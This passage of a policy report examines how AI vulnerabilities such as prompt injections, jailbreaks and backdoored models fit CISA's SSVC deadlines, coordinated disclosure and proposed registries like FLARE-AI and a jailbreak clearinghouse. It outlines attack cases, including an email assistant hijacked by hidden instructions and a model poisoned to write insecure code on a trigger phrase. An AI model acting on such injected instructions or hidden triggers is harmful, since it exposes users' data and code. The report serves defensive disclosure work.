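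Even with an identifier, a prompt injection might not meet the other two tests. CISA describes exploitation as running malicious code without the system owner's permission, and it isn't obvious that a paragraph of English in an email counts as code. EchoLeak had an identifier but would apparently have failed both tests, because there was no known exploitation and customers had nothing to install.

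### CISA's decision tree

On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which combines several of these inputs to set how quickly federal civilian agencies must fix each vulnerability. The method comes from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces a numerical score with a short series of questions leading to a decision.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. The questions are whether the flaw is in KEV, whether strangers can reach the affected system from a public network, whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack, and whether the attack gives total or only partial control of the system.

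| Exposed to the public? | Automatable? | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

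The forensic check is a search for signs that attackers have already broken in. (Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says that every KEV flaw giving total control falls into this group, but CERT/CC's table allows 14 days if the system is not exposed and the attack can't be automated.)

The scheme is meant to let agencies postpone most work. Tenable reports that when CISA tried it at one large agency, only 1% of the findings needed action within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next major upgrade. Tenable sells scanners and welcomes the directive, but the figures are CISA's own. They presumably include only what the agency's scanners had already detected.

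Only the KEV question strictly needs a CVE identifier. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the directive's question is whether the flaw, "as identified by" its CVE number, is in the catalogue. An analyst could answer the other three questions for a jailbreak or a poisoned model, so SSVC is easier to adapt to AI than EPSS or KEV.

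With thousands of findings, few agencies will have time to do this by hand. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes answers to every question except exposure, listed by CVE identifier. An agency that automates the process will therefore get no answers for a flaw without an identifier. The answers come from CISA, not the NVD, so NIST's cutback shouldn't remove them. But a flaw could have a full set of answers and still be missing from an agency's queue because nobody has given the product a name that the scanner recognises.

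### Four findings in one queue

The following queue is an illustration. The agency, the flaws and the EPSS scores are invented, and the deadlines come from CERT/CC's table.

1. **Agent builder.** An old version of a tool for building AI agents runs on a server that anyone can reach from the internet. Attackers are already using a flaw in it to take over servers automatically.
2. **Email assistant.** The agency runs an AI assistant on an internal server to sort incoming mail. A stranger can send an email with hidden instructions and obtain everything stored on the assistant's system. Nobody has seen a real attack.
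3. **Poisoned model.** The agency's programmers have downloaded an open model that writes insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase. A researcher described the problem in a blog post.
4. **Hosted chatbot.** A prompt injection exposed users' conversations for three months. The supplier fixed its own servers and published a short notice.

| Finding | CVE? | Software scanner | EPSS | In KEV? | Deadline | Result |
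|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent builder | Yes | Finds it | 95% | Yes | 3 days and forensic check | Ranked correctly |
| Email assistant | Yes | Finds it | 1% | No | 3 days or 60 days | May be misranked |
| Poisoned model | No | Nothing to match | None | No | None | Never seen |
| Hosted chatbot | No | Out of reach | None | No | None | Never seen |

The system works well for the vulnerability in the agent builder, an ordinary software flaw in an AI product. It would also work for the Langflow flaws in KEV, as long as the agency scanned the machines running Langflow.

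The email assistant's deadline is harder to determine because it depends on what "exposed" means. Tenable describes an exposed system as one that outsiders can reach at an internet address. The assistant is on an internal server, so by that definition it isn't exposed and the agency has 60 days. CERT/CC's definition covers any system that untrusted people can access over a public network, wherever the system is located. An analyst could reasonably say that anybody who can email the assistant has access to it, which would cut the deadline to three days.

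Deadlines are also harder to set because prompts work unreliably. Suppose the injection works one time in five, and CISA decides that an attacker therefore can't "reliably" automate it. The deadline then becomes 14 days if the agency considers the assistant exposed, and the next major upgrade if it doesn't. The definition of partial control includes attacks with only a very low probability of total control, but one in five is probably not low enough, and the tree has no option between "partial" and "total". So two careful people could give the same flaw deadlines as different as three days and next year.

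The agency won't learn about the poisoned model from this process. A file scanner would find no malicious code, and a probing tool would have to guess the trigger phrase by chance. An identifier could help if its record included a digital fingerprint of the model file and the agency kept an inventory of downloaded models to match it against.

An identifier alone would help less with the hosted chatbot, because no scanner can inspect the supplier's servers. The agency could list the services it uses and check new records against that list. Even then, the directive mostly sets repair deadlines, and the supplier has already made the repair. The agency still has to search its own logs, and the directive's closest requirement is the forensic check, which applies only to flaws in KEV.

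The four findings may also be more connected than they look. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys argued at the July forum that vulnerabilities can become more serious in combination, and that CVE records should show this better. If the poisoned model wrote the code for the email assistant, an attacker might use one flaw to reach the other. The directive's questions apply to each flaw separately, so even a complete record for the poisoned model wouldn't make the email assistant's deadline earlier.

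Adding AI flaws to the queue also creates work. Several speakers at the forum said that the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number that attackers use. If every variant of a jailbreak got a number, most would probably be left for the next upgrade, but somebody would still have to process them. A partial answer, from Chris Nims of Capital One, a US bank, is that engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. He said that about 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes from a person. That approach suits a bug in the agency's own code, but the agency can't rewrite the supplier's chatbot, and the quickest fix for the poisoned model is probably to delete it.

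## How fragmentation slows coordinated disclosure and fixes

An agency can delete a poisoned model from its own machines, but only suppliers can repair most AI systems, and someone has to tell them about the flaw first. Disclosing the Triton bug was simple because Wiz only had to notify NVIDIA, which owned the faulty code. Many AI flaws affect several suppliers, either because their products use the same model or because the same attack works on different models. Disclosing these flaws takes much more work, and a shared identifier would save only some of it.

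### One flaw, a dozen suppliers

Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden instructions in a calendar invitation make an AI assistant forward its owner's private messages. A small company built the assistant on a large developer's model. She suspects that eleven other assistants have the same flaw.

She first has to find out whom to tell. The small company may not say whose model it uses, and Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three reporting addresses for different kinds of flaw. Many finders tell only one supplier. Lauren McIlvenny, who works at the institute that runs CERT/CC, explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that finders don't check which other suppliers have the same weakness. An identifier wouldn't help at this stage, because the researcher needs names and addresses.

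The suppliers then have to agree that they are dealing with the same flaw. Somebody still has to compare the twelve assistants, which is hard for the same reasons that duplicates are hard to find. But once a coordinator has done this and assigned a number, everyone can cite the number in later messages without repeating the comparison. Shared labels save less work, because a label such as "indirect prompt injection" may get the report to the right team but doesn't tell a supplier whether its own assistant is vulnerable.

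Everyone also needs the same publication date, because the first supplier to publish may expose the customers of those that haven't finished their fixes. If each of the twelve suppliers has a 90% chance of being ready within 90 days, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are ready is 28% (0.9¹²). This is a good reason to set a deadline instead of waiting for the slowest supplier, since a common ID number for the vulnerability wouldn't help that supplier finish sooner.

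When the suppliers report that they have fixed the flaw, the researcher may want to check. A registry entry could include one test for everyone to run, though she would still need access to each product and a separate result for each. A registry would probably save the most work at publication, since one entry could link to all twelve suppliers' notices. Without a registry, a customer who reads one notice has no easy way to find the other eleven.

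### Which suppliers take reports about AI

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They chose vendors listed by Gartner, a market research company, in nine categories of AI products. They searched for each vendor's policy using search engines, bug bounty platforms and security.txt files, which tell people who find a vulnerability how to contact a website's owner.

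They found 168 policy documents and divided each into elements such as scope, rewards and legal protection. They took 422 passages from the policies of 48 vendors that mentioned AI flaws and sorted the passages by theme. Two of the researchers independently coded 100 passages and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). One of them coded the rest.

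| Vendor's position | Vendors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covers AI flaws in its main programme | 38 | 14% |
| Sends AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel | 8 | 3% |
| Takes reports but has no policy on AI flaws | 115 | 44% |
| Refuses reports about AI | 7 | 3% |
| No reporting channel found | 96 | 36% |

(These groups include 53 vendors whose policies mention AI, not 48, so the smaller rows may be off by a few.)

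Vendors were much more willing to accept flaws described by their effect on security. When policies mentioned flaws described as security breaches, such as unauthorised access to data, they accepted them 91% of the time. Ten vendors accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them. The percentages rest on few policies, but the pattern is plausible. The researcher with the calendar attack would do better to report that an outsider can read users' messages than to report a prompt injection.

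Shared labels would make it easier to see these differences but wouldn't remove them. Seven vendors excluded some AI flaws because they considered the behaviour expected, eight because they saw too little effect on security, and five because they couldn't reproduce the problem. The first two reasons are disagreements about what a vendor should be responsible for, and vendors can disagree about that even if they use the same labels.

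Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Piao and colleagues point out that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a prompt injection flaw despite having such a policy. The lack of any reporting channel at 36% of vendors is a better sign of trouble. The team may have missed some contacts, but other researchers would probably miss them too. The study can't show how long any vendor takes to fix a flaw.

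Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, up to 2024, and several hundred papers from four security conferences. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about content safety. The policies and the papers both concentrated on technical attacks, though vendors were slow to mention some of them. In 2016, academics published an attack that copies a model by querying it. Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, in 2023.

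This lag is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because vendors may have accepted the same reports earlier under general terms. The incident database also relies on news coverage, so it probably has too many embarrassing chatbot answers and too few security flaws that vendors fixed quietly.

### Two jailbreaks in eight assistants

In early 2025 CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks that worked on many developers' assistants with almost the same wording. Both relied on how the attacker framed the conversation. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on 25 April 2025, reports that the first affected eight assistants and the second affected all of them except Meta's. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low-severity on their own, but worried that so many services had the same weakness.

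| Developer | Date CERT/CC told it | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Dated 27 March |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |
| Microsoft | No entry | – | No entry |

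DeepSeek's staff argued that nothing had leaked because their model had invented the supposedly internal details in the example. They called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving the model's defences. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, though its own description of that jailbreak lists DeepSeek among the affected vendors. The two organisations seem to have disagreed about whether a working jailbreak counts as a vulnerability.

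Nobody can check the fixes from CERT/CC's note. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but in six of the seven vendor entries it recorded that it had received no statement. The vendors may have replied informally, but customers still can't tell which of them made changes, when, or whether the changes worked. Trying the jailbreaks now wouldn't answer these questions, because the developers have since replaced the models.

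CERT/CC also publishes the note as a machine-readable file, in which the only product status is DeepSeek's "known not affected". CERT/CC's files of this type allow only "affected" and "not affected", so staff couldn't have recorded a fix there even if a developer had reported one. In another machine-readable copy, CERT/CC left the list of CVE identifiers and the severity scores empty. Someone relying on software that reads these files would get less information than someone reading the note, and might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

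In this case, an experienced coordinator handled both jailbreaks and gave them a common reference, VU#667211. It contacted at least seven developers and published within two months of first contacting them, but it lacked answers from them. This suggests that a shared number may not be the main thing missing.

A vendor's reply doesn't necessarily help much either. Three months earlier, CERT/CC had published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), about a jailbreak in one company's product. The note quotes OpenAI's reply, which thanked the finder and said that the company was "constantly working" to make its models more robust, but that statement didn't commit OpenAI to a date for a fix.

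### Repair without a patch

Developers and application suppliers can respond to a jailbreak or prompt injection in at least three ways. The developer can retrain the model on examples of the attack together with safe responses. This may also stop related attacks, but it takes time and can change how the model answers harmless requests. The developer can also add a filter that inspects requests or answers, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 bypass, which is usually quicker. Finally, the application's supplier can restrict the tools the model can use, so that a successful attack does less damage.

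*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) compares these defences, apart from retraining. The researchers sent AI email agents messages that misled them about the state of the mailbox. With no defence, the attack worked in 73.5% of tests. Four general defences that changed the prompt or marked off untrusted text still let 71% to 73% of the attacks through, and detectors based on language models let through about 70%. A system that limited which tools the agent could use for a given task reduced the success rate to 27%.

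The researchers also built a guard that checked an email's claims against the mail server and then checked whether the user's task justified the proposed action. None of 480 attacks got past it. If the tests were independent, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The researchers designed the guard to stop their own attack, so other attacks may succeed more often.

The most effective fixes in this test were in the application, where the model's developer can't install them, so every supplier of an email agent has to hear about the flaw. If one supplier adds a guard and says nothing, a competitor using the same model will probably leave its own agent unprotected. If the model's developer silently adds a filter that happens to protect both agents, neither supplier will know it depends on that filter, and either could lose the protection by switching to another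 model.

Suppliers that build on an open model also have to install any retrained version themselves. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* warns that an AI system may be hard to update if it depends on a specific version of somebody else's model.

### When a flaw counts as fixed

A jailbreak may have no single repair date. Suppose a developer blocks its exact wording after 2 days, adds a broader filter after 21 days, and releases a retrained model after 120 days. The developer could honestly give any of these as the repair time. If the finder had set a 90-day deadline, the developer could claim to have met it on the second day, while the finder could say the developer missed it by a month.

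CERT/CC has found that conversations with AI developers are often unclear about what "fixing" a vulnerability means. A registry record could remove much of this ambiguity by giving the date and type of each repair and the results of a test run before and after it. Without a registry, a developer could publish the same facts on its blog, but customers would then have to match that post with other suppliers' posts.

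Proving that a repair works is easier if the flaw is in the application's code. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tests for attacks that pass through a model's output. The researchers replay a fixed attack instead of asking the model for a new answer each time, so the result doesn't depend on chance. They accept a patch only if the software builds correctly, blocks the attack in every security test and still passes tests of its ordinary functions.

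This method can't show that a developer has fixed a jailbreak, because that requires testing the model's answers over repeated attempts. A registry entry marked "fixed" would therefore be misleading unless it also gave the number of attempts.

### How long repairs take

No one seems to have published a comparison of repair times for AI flaws with and without an identifier, so the claim that fragmentation delays fixes rests on the mechanisms described above and on testimony from people who report flaws.

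The best measurements concern ordinary software. *SoK* (2026) covers 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to suppliers and gives them 120 days to fix each one. For fixed flaws, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median stayed just inside the deadline, so the prospect of publication may well influence suppliers more than the identifier does, although these figures can't prove it.

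People who find jailbreaks often can't use that pressure because they have signed a bounty programme's secrecy agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already resolved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen to FAR.AI's findings but set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding.

An identifier doesn't guarantee a fix either. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* reported its findings to 67 vendors, four of them makers of agent frameworks and 63 makers of email agents. All four framework vendors acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 email agent vendors did (29%). The work obtained 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws they cover were still unfixed when the paper was published. The paper leaves the identifiers out so that attackers can't use them to find vulnerable products. This is good evidence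 that an identifier alone is not enough, but it can't show that identifiers make no difference, because the paper didn't compare fix times for flaws with and without one.

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the software packages that language model projects depend on. In 28% of cases, the fixed version of a package came out after the flaw became public, with a median wait of 25 days. Even when a fix exists, people may not install it. Only 9 of 52 projects had any pull requests (proposed code changes) addressing vulnerabilities, though 9 is probably an underestimate because some of the others may have upgraded without mentioning security.

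The Triton and Fable 5 cases also suggest that identifiers aren't the deciding factor in how quickly flaws are fixed. NVIDIA took 81 days to patch a bug with CVE identifiers, while Anthropic had its new classifier within 22 days of releasing Fable 5, apparently without any identifier. The repairs were very different and Anthropic had the US government's attention, so the comparison is weak evidence about the average flaw. Still, it suggests that a developer with a strong enough reason to hurry can fix a flaw quickly without a registry.

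It would be difficult to test fairly whether identifiers speed up fixes. Flaws with identifiers tend to have a clear owner and code that somebody can patch, so suppliers would probably fix them faster even without identifiers. Researchers would need to compare similar flaws, such as prompt injections in hosted assistants, at suppliers with different policies on assigning identifiers. They would also need to know when each flaw was reported and fixed, and suppliers rarely publish those dates.

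### Other reasons for delay

Someone who finds a vulnerability can't get it fixed quickly if the vendor has no reporting address. CERT/CC's staff often meet new vendors who are surprised by the disclosure process and want to repeat arguments that the software industry had decades ago. A common registry might eventually help these vendors learn what to expect, but having a named person answer security email would help sooner.

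Testing a model for harmful outputs can violate the developer's usage policy, which puts researchers at legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that promises not to take legal action may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues found some promise of legal protection in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. A researcher who fears a lawsuit may never report a flaw, and assigning identifiers to flaws wouldn't remove that fear.

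Longpre and colleagues suggest that competition discourages developers from sharing reports with rivals. Contracts can also prevent the person who found a flaw from sharing it, since it isn't clear whether someone who has signed a bounty programme's secrecy agreement may tell a second developer about the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers may avoid documenting risks because the documents could later help prove negligence in court. If they are right, some developers would resist a registry for the same reason.

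Google says in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that repairs don't have to take long, and say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking one class is much easier than preventing all jailbreaks. But if a developer doesn't know how to stop an attack, better records will mainly help customers protect themselves while they wait for a fix.

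*SoK* reports that by November 2026, suppliers had fixed only 506 (24%) of the 2,118 flaws reported through a programme called Patch the Planet. These reports concern ordinary software and vary in age and quality, so the low share has several possible causes. Maintainers with such a backlog would still benefit from merging duplicates, but they would also need time to read and update the shared records.

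For a flaw in one supplier's product, these causes probably matter more than the lack of a common identifier, because several of them can stop a report before anyone would assign one. The identifier matters more when many suppliers have the same flaw and one of them already knows how to fix it.

### Telling other suppliers without telling attackers

Wider sharing could help attackers, especially if fixes take months. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 8% with 8 recipients and 49% with 67.

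Security researchers usually handle this with an embargo, an agreed delay before a vulnerability is made public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and finders could still share their results privately with other affected parties. Embargoes therefore allow much more sharing than an indefinite secrecy agreement with one developer, while keeping the attack from the public.

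The coordinator can also give some recipients less detail than others. The twelve assistant makers may need the hidden instruction to test their products, but their customers need only the names of the products, the possible damage and a temporary precaution, such as turning off access to calendars. This would reduce the damage from a leak, although a skilled attacker might work out the rest from a short description.

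Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can already share information about jailbreaks under an agreement the Forum arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it more and to publish how much they use it. The agreement could help a large developer warn its main competitors, but the small company with the vulnerable calendar assistant would presumably get the warning only if its model supplier passed it on.

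## Proposals for a shared registry or shared reporting

People have proposed bringing scattered AI findings together by widening CVE, building a separate AI database, sending one report to many recipients, setting up a clearinghouse for jailbreaks, or letting many organisations issue identification numbers independently. These designs would improve different steps between finding a flaw and fixing it. In the table, "matching" means telling whether two reports describe the same flaw.

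| Design | Naming | Matching | Scoring | Scanning | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More CVE numbering authorities | Yes, for flaws CVE accepts | Partly | No | Yes, for software with versions | Partly |
| Separate AI database | Yes | Partly | Left open | Only if products list their models | Little |
| FLARE-AI | No | A common format helps | No | No | Yes |
| Jailbreak clearinghouse | Privately | Privately | Yes | No | Yes |
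| GCVE | Yes | Could get worse | No | Partly | No |

### More numbering authorities for CVE

In the summer of 2026, the CVE Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) for flaws that their models discover in certain software, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The pilot will run for six months, and the programme will then decide whether to continue, change or end it.

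The pilot mainly concerns AI models that find bugs in other people's software, and is not a registry of AI flaws. OpenAI was already the CNA for its own products, which is a separate role.

Under the CVE Program's rules, a laboratory must leave the assignment of a number to the supplier if the supplier is itself a CNA. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the laboratory must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible. In all other cases, the laboratory must tell the supplier that it can choose any CNA to assign the number. If no CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the laboratory can assign the number and publish the record itself.

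Suppose Claude discovers a prompt injection flaw in a small company's AI help desk, which runs commands hidden in customers' emails. If the company isn't a CNA and its security policy doesn't name one, Anthropic could assign the flaw an identifier through the pilot 72 hours after writing to the company. But if Claude found the same flaw in ChatGPT, Anthropic would have to leave the identifier to OpenAI, which generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers.

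The 72 hours are for the supplier to choose a CNA, not to repair the flaw. Laboratories must also notify suppliers before going public and, where they can, avoid exposing users to unfixed flaws. Still, the document lets a laboratory "assign and publish" after 72 hours, and a volunteer who maintains an open-source project might need months to write a patch. The programme could resolve this conflict by stating that laboratories may assign the number after 72 hours but should withhold the details until the agreed disclosure date.

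The duty to check for duplicates is also hard to fulfil. A laboratory can search published records, but Anthropic can't see what OpenAI has found and not yet published, and both companies' models may be reading the same popular code. CVE Board minutes mention a draft "dibs" protocol for a related problem, disputes between CNAs over who should number a flaw published without an identifier. In August the Board planned a small group to review scope, duplicates and credit. It confirmed that the pilot operates within the existing rules, so it doesn't make jailbreaks any more eligible.

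Some of the pilot's other requirements would suit AI flaws. A person has to validate each finding, and the laboratory should propose a fix or mitigation where feasible. The programme also suggests questions for the laboratory to ask its model, such as whether customers can add other controls or change the configuration. When nobody can patch a prompt injection, the answers to these questions may be the most useful part of the record.

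Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for expanding CVE. The company, which sells security products, says that CVE excludes harmful artefacts such as poisoned datasets and backdoored models. This overstates the exclusion, since CNAs may already assign CVE IDs to public products that someone has tampered with. However, a clear recommendation to do so would probably make the results more consistent. The company argues more convincingly that new standards would reach security teams fastest through CVE, because they already use it.

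The programme can also authorise CNAs that specialise in AI. According to Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane*, one such CNA is the Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation, which works on the security of AI agents. A specialist might judge prompt injections more consistently than a general CNA. However, a supplier that is a CNA would still get the first chance to assign numbers to flaws in its own products.

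Another change could make AI records harder to write. In September the CVE Board started work on changing "should" to "must" in the rule that each identifier covers one vulnerability. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, since a scanner can't properly check for three flaws that share one identifier. But it would stop a CNA from grouping loosely related jailbreaks in one record, even if customers would prefer that.

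### A separate database for AI

Fazelnia and colleagues think that CVE and CWE can't properly describe flaws that come from data or learned behaviour. They propose an Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Database with its own identifiers and list of weaknesses. Suppliers, researchers and bug bounty companies could act as numbering authorities, which would receive reports, assign identifiers and fill in the records.

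Each record would have 15 minimum elements. The sample below applies them to an invented case, an open model that writes insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase.

| Element | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| AI-CVE ID | AI-CVE-2026-0042 |
| AI model details | CedarCode 7B, a code-writing model, version 1.2 |
| Weakness type | Insufficient validation of training data |
| Root cause | An attacker added 300 doctored examples to a public dataset |
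| Impact | The model writes database code that outsiders can manipulate |
| Severity score | None, for lack of an agreed scale |
| Affected software and products | CedarCode 7B version 1.2 and two coding assistants built on it |
| Exploitability | The trigger phrase has to appear in a request; 46 of 50 attempts worked |
| Description | The finder's account of the backdoor, without the phrase |
| Mitigation | Replace version 1.2 with 1.3 and review code written since June |
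| References | The developer's notice and the finder's article |
| Report date | 3 September 2026 |
| Reported by | A university team |
| Vendor | Cedar Labs |
| Status | Fixed in version 1.3; none of 300 attempts worked |

With this, a customer would know which version to remove and what else to check. Fazelnia and colleagues don't require the counts of attempts, but "fixed" means little without them. Adding a digital fingerprint of the model file would also let people find copies under other names.

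The weakness type is the hardest field to fill in. The proposed list has four classes: validation that lets malicious samples through, poor filtering of noisy or altered data, learning algorithms that crafted inputs can mislead or corrupt, and missing privacy safeguards. The doctored examples could plausibly belong to any of the first three. In one sample entry, "Inadequate Input Filtering", Fazelnia and colleagues say that the weakness arises when a model is in use. Elsewhere they say that a defence against poisoning, which happens during training, targets the same weakness.

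None of the classes clearly fits a jailbreak in which a model understands a harmful request and answers it anyway. The proposal seems designed around older research on classifiers. Its worked example is a membership inference attack, in which someone trains imitations of a model to learn how it responds to data it was trained on, then uses this to infer whether a particular person's record was in the original training set.

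That example also shows how hard the form is to complete. It puts Google's and Amazon's services under one number, though CVE's rules would probably give them separate ones unless they shared code. It lists Facebook as the model's creator. It gives a severity of 9.0 out of 10, though the accompanying text says reliable scoring needs more research. The form's designers presumably filled in the example more carefully than a busy volunteer would, and AVID's early contributors disliked filling in a long form.

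The proposal's most promising part may be its AI bill of materials, a list of the models, data and software inside a product. If a coding assistant's list named CedarCode 7B version 1.2 as its base model, a scanner could match the assistant to the record even if its users had never heard of CedarCode. This would work only if suppliers published such lists in a common format, and some may not want to reveal whose model they use.

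### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI takes a different approach and leaves the existing databases in place. Longpre and colleagues built it after their survey of reporting systems, so that a finder could write one report and send it to everyone concerned. The form accepts any kind of flaw and opens with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm to people, rights, property or infrastructure?
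2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The first two answers determine which questions come next. Someone who has seen a prompt injection only in a test would answer no and then yes, and the form would ask about a possible attacker. Someone reporting that a chatbot's unintended error had injured a patient could skip the questions about an attacker. Answering yes to the third question stops the ordinary process and brings up guidance on which authorities to contact, because even possessing this kind of evidence can be a crime.

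The form has up to 30 fields, 6 of them required, so it could save a lot of work for a finder who would otherwise fill in several forms. It would save less if recipients wrote back for more detail, as Longpre and colleagues expect some to do. A finder who wants payment would presumably still have to use the developer's bounty programme.

The software then produces a report in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of information, such as the model's name or the steps for reproducing the flaw, so that other programs can import it without anyone retyping it. When the finder names an affected model, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to its developer and to relevant security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The finder chooses among dozens of recipients, and FLARE-AI sends the report through programming interfaces or official email addresses. The finder can also download the report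 as a file and send it manually.

FLARE-AI keeps no central copy of the reports and cannot publish them itself. It would therefore help the twelfth supplier of a vulnerable assistant hear about the flaw, but a customer could look the flaw up later only if one of the report's recipients published an entry.

The evidence that FLARE-AI works is thin so far. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They ran into ambiguous terms, questions without an "unknown" option and file uploads with nowhere to explain the file, and the team fixed these problems. Such sessions are good for improving a form, but they can't show whether people report more flaws or whether developers respond sooner, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research. A fair test might randomly assign people who find flaws to FLARE-AI or the existing forms, then measure how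 many affected developers acknowledged each report and how long they took.

Making reports easier to send could also shift work from finders to recipients. If ten people found the same jailbreak and each reported it to the same five organisations, each organisation would receive ten reports, nine of them duplicates. Without FLARE-AI, some of the five might not have heard about the jailbreak at all, which would be worse for their users. But the benefit depends on recipients agreeing on which reports are duplicates, and a common format makes reports easier to compare without ensuring agreement. If several databases published the same report separately, FLARE-AI could scatter the records further.

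### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take in jailbreaks, grade them, tell every affected developer, and help the finders publish. They model it on CERT/CC. Suppose a researcher's jailbreak works on four companies' models. Under their proposal, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The researcher passes an identity check and submits the jailbreak once.
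2. Outside specialists check whether the models' answers would really help someone cause harm, and staff grade the jailbreak on a common scale.
3. All four developers and the relevant government bodies hear about it at the same time, under an embargo long enough to allow a fix.
4. If one developer has examples that help a filter recognise the attack, the clearinghouse shares them with the other three.
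5. After the embargo, the researcher publishes an account under her own name and receives a bounty that the developers fund.

This proposal would address several causes of delay, including missing contact addresses and secrecy agreements that don't clearly let a finder warn a second developer. It would also stop companies from grading their own jailbreaks, which they have a reason to call minor. The grading would not be fully independent, because developers would pay the bounties and help write the scale. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but may also have an interest in how the field organises such work.

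The public would get totals for each model, including the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long the developer took to fix them. Researchers need these repair times to find out whether better coordination speeds up fixes. But a bank couldn't use the totals to find out whether a particular attack affected its assistant. Publishing only totals may be right for a jailbreak that helps with chemical weapons. For a prompt injection that steals email, customers could use an individual record to check their logs.

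A clearinghouse would take time to set up, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest measures that developers could adopt now. Developers could limit secrecy agreements to full prompts and harmful outputs, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They could also let an independent expert hear appeals against their grades. A developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership approved, and would have to count these cases in its published statistics.

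### Numbering without a centre

GCVE is a decentralised numbering system that lets organisations number flaws without waiting for the CVE Program to accept them. Each participating organisation has its own number, which it includes in every identifier it issues. For example, a hypothetical organisation with the number 9000 could issue GCVE-9000-2026-0001 without asking a central office for a block of identifiers. The organisation would decide what counted as a vulnerability, check the evidence and publish the record.

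CVE records appear in this system under the number 0. For example, CIRCL lists GitLab's CVE-2026-96893 as GCVE-0-2026-96893, so anyone who knows one name can derive the other.

GCVE's appeal for AI flaws is that AVID or 0DIN could number jailbreaks under rules written for jailbreaks. However, they could give the same jailbreak different identifiers, because GCVE's format only prevents two organisations from issuing the same identifier. Somebody would have to notice the duplicate and link the records, and there is no equivalent of a CVE Root to settle a dispute.

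Publicly grading the quality of records might partly make up for weaker central control. CIRCL's pages grade CNAs on their records from the last 180 days, and in October 2026 Amazon had an A (94 out of 100) and GitLab a C (75). Similar grades could embarrass an organisation that published careless AI records. However, the grades presumably measure how complete the records are, so an organisation could score well even if some of its records described flaws that don't exist.

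### What governments have built or required

In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing flaws in critical software rather than in AI systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform the government runs with the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. The programme concentrates on open-source software.

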